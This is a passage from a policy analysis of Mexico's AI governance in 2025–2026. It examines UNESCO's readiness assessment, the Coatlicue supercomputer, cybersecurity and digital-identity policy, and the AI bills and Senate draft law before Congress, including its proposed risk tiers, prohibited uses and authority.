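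Universities and the government have begun to respond. UNAM (2026) is buying a cluster of at least three petaflops. *México apuesta por el supercómputo y la IA con nuevo clúster científico* (Toribio, 2026) describes a national cluster for high-performance computing and AI that universities, research centres and the federal government created in June 2026.

The largest project is Coatlicue, a public supercomputer that President Sheinbaum presented in November 2025. Its planned capacity of 314 petaflops is 157 times that of the largest existing machine, if both figures use the same numerical precision. (Vazquez and the official he quotes give the speed as 314 billion operations per second, which is too low by a factor of a million.) The estimated cost is 6 billion pesos. Mexico News Daily's *Mexico’s eagerly awaited supercomputing program launches* reported that construction would begin in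 the second half of 2026 and could take two years. Even on that schedule, the supercomputer might not open until 2028. In October 2026 the project was still at the stage of soil studies and permits.

Secihti (2025), the federal science ministry, lists four uses for Coatlicue: public problems that need heavy computing, scientific research, support for new businesses, and paid services to companies. These uses partly follow recommendation 4.4.2, which favours investment in supercomputing and data centres, with private participation where useful. UNESCO also wants infrastructure to serve schools, research and health care first. Coatlicue's planned government work includes forecasting the weather and searching 41 billion invoices for tax fraud.

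Aztec Reports' *Coatlicue* notes that some analysts fear the state could use the Coatlicue supercomputer for surveillance, because Mexico has a history of using Pegasus spyware against journalists and opposition politicians. The machine would not collect personal data by itself, but agencies might combine databases on it, so the rules on access matter more than the hardware. A technical committee will coordinate the machine's operation. Secihti's *Instalación del Comité de Supercomputadora Coatlicue impulsa soberanía tecnológica* (2026) names members from government, research centres and universities, and advisers from bodies such as the navy and the tax authority, but no human rights or data protection body.

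UNESCO makes a clear mistake in its figures on data centres. It counts 36 certified centres and calculates 0.28 per million inhabitants, which is correct for a population of about 130 million. It then gives the same 0.28 for all 166 centres, when the answer is about 1.28, so its statement that Mexico has less than one data centre per million people is false for the full count. Neither number measures computing power, since a single large site can hold more equipment than dozens of small ones. The 2022 Global Cloud Ecosystem Index, which ranks Mexico 60th of 72 countries for data centres, is better evidence of weakness. However, it predates the group of data centres that Amazon opened in Querétaro in January 2025, when the company announced more than 5 billion dollars of investment over 15 years.

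This growth makes the lack of an environmental policy for AI more important. UNESCO found that Mexico's rules on environmental impact apply to construction, emissions and the use of natural resources, but not to the development or use of AI. The existing rules might cover a data centre as a building, but nobody would have to assess the energy used to train a model there. UNESCO introduces its advice on infrastructure by mentioning energy and sustainability, but makes no specific recommendation on either. UNAM went further in its own purchase, choosing a liquid cooling system that uses no water.

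The broadest recommendation on infrastructure, 4.4.1, is for a state policy that treats digital transformation as a cultural change in all areas of life. This is too vague to guide a budget. The report later gives more useful details, including common data formats and new organisations to check whether AI systems meet ethical standards.

### Cybersecurity

Mexico had no dedicated cybersecurity law in 2024, despite more than 11 legislative proposals since 2018. It had expressed support in 2014 for the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's treaty on cybercrime, but the Senate had not ratified it. The national centre for responding to cyberattacks belonged to the National Guard.

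Mexico's weakness in cybersecurity became obvious in 2022, when hackers broke into the defence ministry's systems. A bill for a federal cybersecurity law followed in the Chamber of Deputies in April 2023. Critics objected that it could lead to censorship, invade privacy and give the military control over cybersecurity, and its sponsor asked to withdraw it in March 2024.

UNESCO partly addresses the objection about the military by recommending that Mexico distinguish clearly between national security, which protects critical services, and the security of citizens, with separate procedures for managing risk (4.1.3). It does not say which civilian body should be in charge. It also recommends public education (4.1.4), financial incentives for small companies to meet security standards and share information about attacks (4.1.5), and enough public money to keep government systems safe (4.1.6).

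The proposed legal framework for cybersecurity (4.1.1) covers privacy, the explanation of algorithmic decisions and checks for bias, as well as attacks on computers. The first three also belong in AI or data protection law, so including them in a cybersecurity statute risks the duplication that UNESCO warns against elsewhere. Openness also conflicts with security, because an attacker could use a detailed description of a fraud-detection system to evade it, and UNESCO does not suggest any limits on disclosure.

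The Agencia de Transformación Digital y Telecomunicaciones has since prepared a national cybersecurity plan for 2025–2030, which fills part of the gap in federal planning. The plan can direct government agencies, but creating new crimes or imposing general duties on private companies requires a statute.

### The single digital identity

Recommendation 4.1.2 calls for a single digital identity system, run by an independent operator, to stop the spread of public and private databases of personal and biometric data, such as fingerprints. A bank, for example, could ask the operator to confirm a customer's identity without storing a fingerprint itself, so there would be fewer databases to attack. But the central system would become a more valuable target, and people cannot replace leaked fingerprints as they can a leaked password.

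Mexico adopted a single identity in July 2025, but without an independent operator. Congress made the population registry code (CURP), which residents already had, into a national identity document with a photograph and fingerprints. The National Population Registry, an office of the interior ministry, operates it.

The government defends the reform mainly as a way to find Mexico's more than 100,000 missing people, because authorities can compare records from different institutions. It also expects simpler procedures and less identity fraud. Digital rights groups such as R3D object that a central biometric register makes mass surveillance easier and exposes everyone to the effects of a breach. The abolition of INAI strengthens their case, since the executive now both runs the register and supervises data protection.

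The search for missing people is a serious reason to connect records, but it does not require the interior ministry to control the whole system. An independent operator could answer specific requests and log them for a court to inspect. One possible model is Mexico's electoral institute, an autonomous body that holds voters' fingerprints and issues the card most adults use as identification. UNESCO does not discuss that option.

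The electoral institute, the tax authority and many banks hold their own biometric records, so a central register also adds one more database unless they delete theirs.

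## The assessment and Mexico's AI bills and strategy

Mexico still had no general AI law in early December 2026, almost two and a half years after UNESCO launched its assessment. The Senate's AI commission had drafted one that follows several parts of UNESCO's advice, but President Claudia Sheinbaum then announced forums on regulation for 2027. The assessment most clearly influenced the work of ANIA, which had requested it. Its influence on the bills in Congress is harder to show, because the ideas they share with the assessment also appear elsewhere, notably in European law.

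### Evidence of influence

The assessment's strongest link to Mexican AI policy is ANIA's proposal for a national AI agenda for 2024–2030, since UNESCO states that its method guided the proposal. This is weak evidence of wider influence, however, because ANIA took part in the discussions behind the assessment and the two documents were therefore likely to agree. The timing was also poor. The legislature in which ANIA worked ended on 31 August 2024, less than two months after the assessment's launch, and Sheinbaum took office on 1 October, so the advice reached a Congress and a president who had not asked for it.

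UNESCO also has a roadmap for the state of Guanajuato. The state can act on it without waiting for Congress, but the roadmap is UNESCO's own follow-up work, so it is not evidence that the federal government acted on the national report.

Elsewhere, the evidence of influence is mostly similarity. Slides on the science ministry's website describe Mexico's fall in the Government AI Readiness Index, as UNESCO's report does, but anyone can take those ranks directly from Oxford Insights. A bill that sorts AI systems by risk matches recommendation 2.4, but its drafters could have copied the idea from the European Union's AI Act. A citation would show that a bill's sponsors knew of the assessment, but showing that it changed their text would require further evidence, such as an earlier draft without the idea or an idea found only in UNESCO's report.

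### The bills in Congress

UNESCO lists AI bills in an annex but does not analyse those from 2023. This fits its order of work, since it is hard to tell whether a bill fills a gap without the map and the inventory of rules. The drawback is that legislators received general principles but no opinion on the bills before them.

UNESCO warns about adding the words "artificial intelligence" to existing statutes. If a criminal code already punishes fraud by any means, for example, a clause on fraud committed with AI forbids nothing new. The clause could also do harm, because a defence lawyer might argue that offences without one do not cover crimes committed with AI.

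A new law can also fail if it defines AI badly. The introduction to Madero's (2023) bill, *Ley que Regula el Uso de la Inteligencia Artificial*, describes AI as computer systems that try to imitate human behaviour and thought but cannot tell good from evil. The second half would be useless in a legal definition, because no program that scores loan applications can tell good from evil, whether or not it uses AI. Following UNESCO's advice to harmonise definitions with international ones would avoid this problem.

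The next legislature produced more bills. The Gaceta Parlamentaria (2025), the official gazette of the Chamber of Deputies, published one from the governing party, Morena, in April 2025. Senator Guerra Mena (2025) proposed the *Ley General para el Uso y Control de la Inteligencia Artificial*, and Senator Ruiz Ruiz (2026) proposed the *Ley Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial*. These bills and two others from the gazette would each create a complete new statute.

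| Date | Sponsor | Proposed statute | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 April 2025 | Gabriela Jiménez and other Morena deputies | Federal law for ethical, sovereign and inclusive AI | Gaceta Parlamentaria |
| 17 September 2025 | Óscar Bautista, Green Party deputy | General law for the ethical and technological development of AI | Gaceta Parlamentaria |
| 3 December 2025 | Juanita Guerra, Green Party senator | General law for the use and control of AI in the public and private sectors | Guerra Mena |
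| 11 February 2026 | Karina Ruiz, Morena senator | National AI law | Ruiz Ruiz |
| 17 June 2026 | Ana Isabel González and Mónica Sandoval, PRI deputies | General law for the regulation and ethical use of AI | Gaceta Parlamentaria |

Other bills start from a specific problem and would amend existing laws. In April 2026 the Gaceta Parlamentaria (2026) published a proposal from the opposition party PAN on liability for automated transport, which would change the federal civil and criminal codes and two transport laws. The previous day's issue included a Green Party bill on the ethical use of AI in the courts.

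El Universal's *Eruviel Ávila alista ley en materia de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reported in June that the deputy Eruviel Ávila was preparing another AI bill, and by November the deputies Patricia Mercado and Mariana Benítez were also working on one.

The civil liberties organisation ARTICLE 19 (2025) criticised legislators' proposals for showing a poor understanding of AI and its effects on human rights. It also found their treatment of algorithmic transparency shallow, and wanted transparency to cover governments that use AI as well as the companies that develop it.

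Narrower reforms have had more success. Federal rules now cover the cloning of artists' voices and images and the algorithms that manage work on digital platforms, according to El Economista's *México regula la inteligencia artificial por sectores mientras aplaza la ley general* (2026). This approach is close to UNESCO's preference for changing existing law only where necessary, although it did not require an inventory first. However, it does not help people harmed by systems outside the chosen sectors.

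### The missing constitutional power

Article 124 of the Constitution reserves to the states and Mexico City any power it does not expressly give to federal officials. A file from the Senado de la República therefore argues for expressly giving Congress power over AI, to remove any doubt about its authority.

Congress can already regulate many uses of AI through its powers over matters such as commerce and communications. A general law needs a firmer basis because it also assigns duties to states and municipalities. In Garduño (2025), *From Data to Principles*, Senator Rolando Zapata Bello, who chairs the Senate's AI commission, says this division of powers is an aim of the proposed law.

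In August 2026 Jiménez, deputy leader of Morena in the Chamber of Deputies, proposed amending article 73, which lists the powers of Congress, to let Congress pass laws on the use and implementation of AI systems. According to *Proponen facultar a Congreso para legislar en materia de IA* (Navarrete Lezama, 2026), she named seven states that had legislated on AI and synthetic content since 2024 and warned that Mexico was heading for 32 parallel regimes. She also noted that the Supreme Court had pointed out the lack of a federal framework when it reviewed a state rule on AI.

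Different state rules burden companies that offer the same service across the country, but they also let states try out solutions before Congress imposes one on everybody. How much of this freedom states keep depends on the wording of the amendment. The Senate commission's version would let Congress distribute powers between the federation and the states, while the phrase quoted from Jiménez's bill mentions only the power to pass laws.

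Either version of the amendment needs approval from two-thirds of the legislators present in each chamber and a majority of the state legislatures. That makes the amendment harder to pass than the general law, but a general law passed without it risks a constitutional challenge.

### The Senate commission's draft

The draft with the broadest support comes from the Senate's AI commission. In its first year, the commission heard from specialists and examined bills on topics such as algorithmic transparency, impersonation and high-risk systems, Vocero reported. In July 2025 it published a working document for a general law to regulate and promote AI. The commission proposes first changing article 73 and article 3, which covers education and science, and estimates that Congress would then have to harmonise 17 other laws.

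A fuller draft circulated in April 2026. Zapata said it resulted from 16 months of work and meetings with 72 specialists, and all the parties in Congress took part, according to Mexico News Daily's *Mexico gears up to regulate AI, with prison sentences for wrongful uses*.

The commission announced on 21 April that it was ready to file a bill, and on 30 April that it was still preparing the legal framework together with a national plan. The session ended that week without the draft reaching the full Senate. In July, El Economista still described the design as a proposal that had yet to become a bill. El Cronista's *Adios inteligencia artificial quieren restringir el uso en los celulares* overstates the draft's status by reporting that the Senate had "presented" the proposal.

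In the autumn, the Mexican Academy of Communication made 58 proposals on a Senate AI text after 12 of its academics had reviewed it, according to Quadratín's *Presentó AMDC 58 propuestas al Senado para fortalecer ley sobre IA* (2026). Quadratín calls the text an *iniciativa*, the Spanish term for a bill, but the press had used similar language about the unfiled April draft, so the word alone does not prove that the commission had filed the text.

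The table compares UNESCO's advice with the 2025 working document and the 2026 draft, as El Economista, El Cronista and Mexico News Daily describe them.

| Subject | UNESCO's advice | Commission's proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Existing rules | Make an inventory before changing the law | A count of 17 laws to harmonise afterwards |
| Risk | More duties for more dangerous uses | Four levels: prohibited, high, limited and minimal |
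| Prohibited uses | Consider banning the most dangerous systems | Bans on cognitive manipulation, social scoring, sexual deepfakes without consent and tools for fraud, among others |
| Liability | Set out who is responsible at each stage of a system's life | Three grades of offence, with penalties up to permanent closure; no reported rule on compensation |
| Sandboxes | Let companies test products under supervision | Certification, tax relief and credit; no reported sandbox |
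| Authority | Technical and managerial autonomy | A national AI authority that can issue certificates and impose penalties; no reported guarantee of autonomy |
| Participation | A role in decisions for companies, academics and civil society | An advisory council with public, private, academic and social members |

The draft matches the assessment most closely on risk, but the European model is an equally likely source for that. None of the three descriptions mentions UNESCO's most distinctive idea, the causal map of the AI ecosystem. This comparison gives little reason to think that the assessment directly shaped the draft.

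The draft is firmer than UNESCO on prohibited uses, and critics have focused on these prohibitions. Víctor Ruiz, head of the cybersecurity company SILIKN, warned that authorities could interpret terms such as "cognitive manipulation" broadly unless the law defines them precisely. A loose definition might cover an ordinary political advertisement that an AI system had aimed at anxious voters. Zapata replied that the draft does not censor opinions or penalise lawful political communication, but courts would have to apply its wording, whatever the intention behind it.

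Penalties also leave part of the liability problem unsolved, because a fine punishes a company without compensating the people its system has harmed. The PAN's transport bill comes closer to UNESCO's advice on liability because it would amend the civil code, although only for one kind of technology. Ruiz Ruiz's separate bill is stronger on deterrence. Its article 43 would allow fines in proportion to the effects of an offence and the benefit gained from it, so a large company could not treat a small fixed fine as a cost of business.

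The proposed authority would coordinate national policy, issue certificates, impose penalties and report annually on new risks. El Cronista writes that the law would also create the Agencia de Transformación Digital y Telecomunicaciones as the technical and operational arm of the federal government, although that agency already exists. The division of work between the two bodies matters because an agency that runs digital government should not supervise systems it has built or bought. López-Portillo (2026), in *¿Qué ley de IA necesita México?*, prefers an independent body with its own resources and clear powers. Ruiz Ruiz would create a new national agency to classify AI systems and set the criteria for assessing their impact.

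Participation is weaker than UNESCO recommended, since members of an advisory council can object to a decision but not vote it down. It may be an advantage that AI companies can't block decisions. The council's value to civil society would depend on whether the authority had to publish the council's advice and respond to it.

The draft goes beyond UNESCO's main legal advice in some areas. It would create an observatory to detect bias against women and vulnerable groups, and a national fund for AI development. It would also protect "neurorights", meaning mental privacy and freedom of thought, from technological interference. Chile put neurorights in its constitution in 2021, although El Cronista expects the Mexican provision to set a precedent in Latin America.

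### Law and strategy

UNESCO wanted the national AI strategy to be part of the National Development Plan, the six-year programme that guides federal policy. The plan for 2025–2030 has a cross-cutting theme on public innovation and national technology, but none of its main themes is devoted to AI. The digital agency's cybersecurity plan and the science ministry's supercomputer project each cover part of what a strategy would include.

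By September 2026, the government had a document called a national AI plan. Yet on 22 September, specialists at UNAM's legal research institute warned that Congress was moving towards a law while the country still lacked a national vision for AI (Navarrete Lezama, 2026, *Avanza ley de IA entre alertas por falta de una estrategia nacional*). Both can be true, because a government can publish a plan without deciding what role the country should play in AI, or without convincing others that it has decided.

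Salma Jalife, president of the research centre Centro México Digital, asked for that role to come first. She pointed to a lack of investment, infrastructure and skills, and questioned why people would write rules before they understand the models and algorithms they want to regulate. Her colleague Alberto Farca called for separate strategies for health, education and industry. He thought Mexican AI depended above all on turning public records into usable data, which UNESCO had also recommended.

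Zapata wants a flexible general law based on principles that would allow self-regulation for some systems and require the state to issue a national strategy. According to Vocero, he has also described the law as a legal norm and the strategy as a separate executive document. A legal requirement to issue a strategy would address a weakness of the assessment, which no ministry had promised to follow. But it would achieve little without a deadline and a budget, since a government could comply by publishing a short list of aims.

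The deputy Hugo Luna favours a brief general law as a "flight plan", with later reforms in fields such as health, education, finance and intellectual property. This would make the first law easier to pass and keep up to date. The risk is that Congress passes the general principles and never legislates for the sectors where people need specific rights. Pablo Pruneda, of the UNAM institute, also supports general principles followed by rules for each sector. He thinks Mexico started late and should learn from the European, US and Chinese models without copying them.

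UNESCO only partly supports those who want a strategy before a law, because it places the legal framework before the strategy. Passing the law first would be consistent with that order, and omitting the preparatory work is the greater departure from UNESCO's approach. The commission's hearings gathered opinions from 72 specialists but did not show how one measure would strengthen or cancel another. The commission's count of 17 laws is closer to an inventory, but it covers what else would have to change under a proposed statute, not what existing statutes already solve.

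Industry does not oppose all regulation. Sofía Pérez Gasqué, who heads the information technology association AMITI, told El Economista that Mexico will have an AI law. Companies already face scattered obligations, including European rules if they offer services in Europe. A general law could make these obligations easier to follow, but only if it replaces or coordinates them instead of adding more.

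Mexican experts in the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence took a different approach. In *Hacia una política soberana de inteligencia artificial centrada en derechos humanos*, Ricaurte, Cortés and colleagues (2024) call for a sovereign policy that prevents harm and distributes the benefits of AI for the general welfare. Jalife is one of the nine authors, which helps to explain her later emphasis on national capacity. Like UNESCO, the group is concerned with rights, but it focuses more on who controls the technology. A law requiring a foreign company to explain its system, for example, would not by itself enable Mexico to build an alternative.

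Mexico is a major supplier of AI hardware, but a server assembled there and shipped abroad adds nothing to the computing power available to Mexican researchers. Mexico exported computer servers worth 82.9 billion dollars in the first half of 2026, according to López Martínez (2026) in *Inteligencia artificial*, and 93.9% of its server exports over the 12 months to June went to the United States. López Martínez concludes that the country needs institutions to match its industrial importance. He proposes a national law with common guarantees, specialised supervision and a clear way for developers to show that an application is safe.

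### The forums planned for 2027

Pressure for a law grew in late 2026. In October, legislators and specialists at the Senate called for regulation suited to Mexico's circumstances (Hoy Tamaulipas, *Senado busca regular inteligencia artificial ante riesgos para empleos y privacidad*, 2026). In November, specialists, officials and business people at a meeting called México IA+ said that AI was advancing faster than the law (El Imparcial, *México enfrenta el reto de regular la inteligencia artificial ante los riesgos*, 2026). Congress aimed to legislate before the end of the year, but López-Portillo warned that a hurried law could do as much damage as having no rules.

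Sheinbaum had been more cautious. In July she was preparing a proposal on AI and minors, and in September she called for a public debate and opposed banning the technology, according to Uribe (2026), in *Sheinbaum llama al debate sobre impacto de la IA en el mundo*. On 3 December she called regulation indispensable and said Mexico could not fall behind, according to Castillo Vázquez (2026), in *México no puede quedarse atrás en la regulación de la IA*. But she also announced discussions in 2027 with specialists, legislators and representatives of different sectors, according to El Imparcial's *Sheinbaum anuncia foros para regular la inteligencia artificial en México durante 2027* (2026).

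Zócalo's *Aplaza Sheinbaum a 2027 foros para regular la inteligencia artificial en México* (2026) presents this as a postponement. Congress can legally pass a law without waiting for the forums, but that is unlikely because Morena leads the majority in both chambers and the autumn session ends on 15 December.

The forums could supply the missing map and inventory if the organisers assign that work to someone. If they only collect opinions, they will largely repeat the hearings that ANIA held in 2023 and the Senate commission has held since. Time is also limited because Mexico elects a new Chamber of Deputies in June 2027. Unless Congress acts in the session from February to April, the general law will probably depend on deputies who took no part in drafting it.
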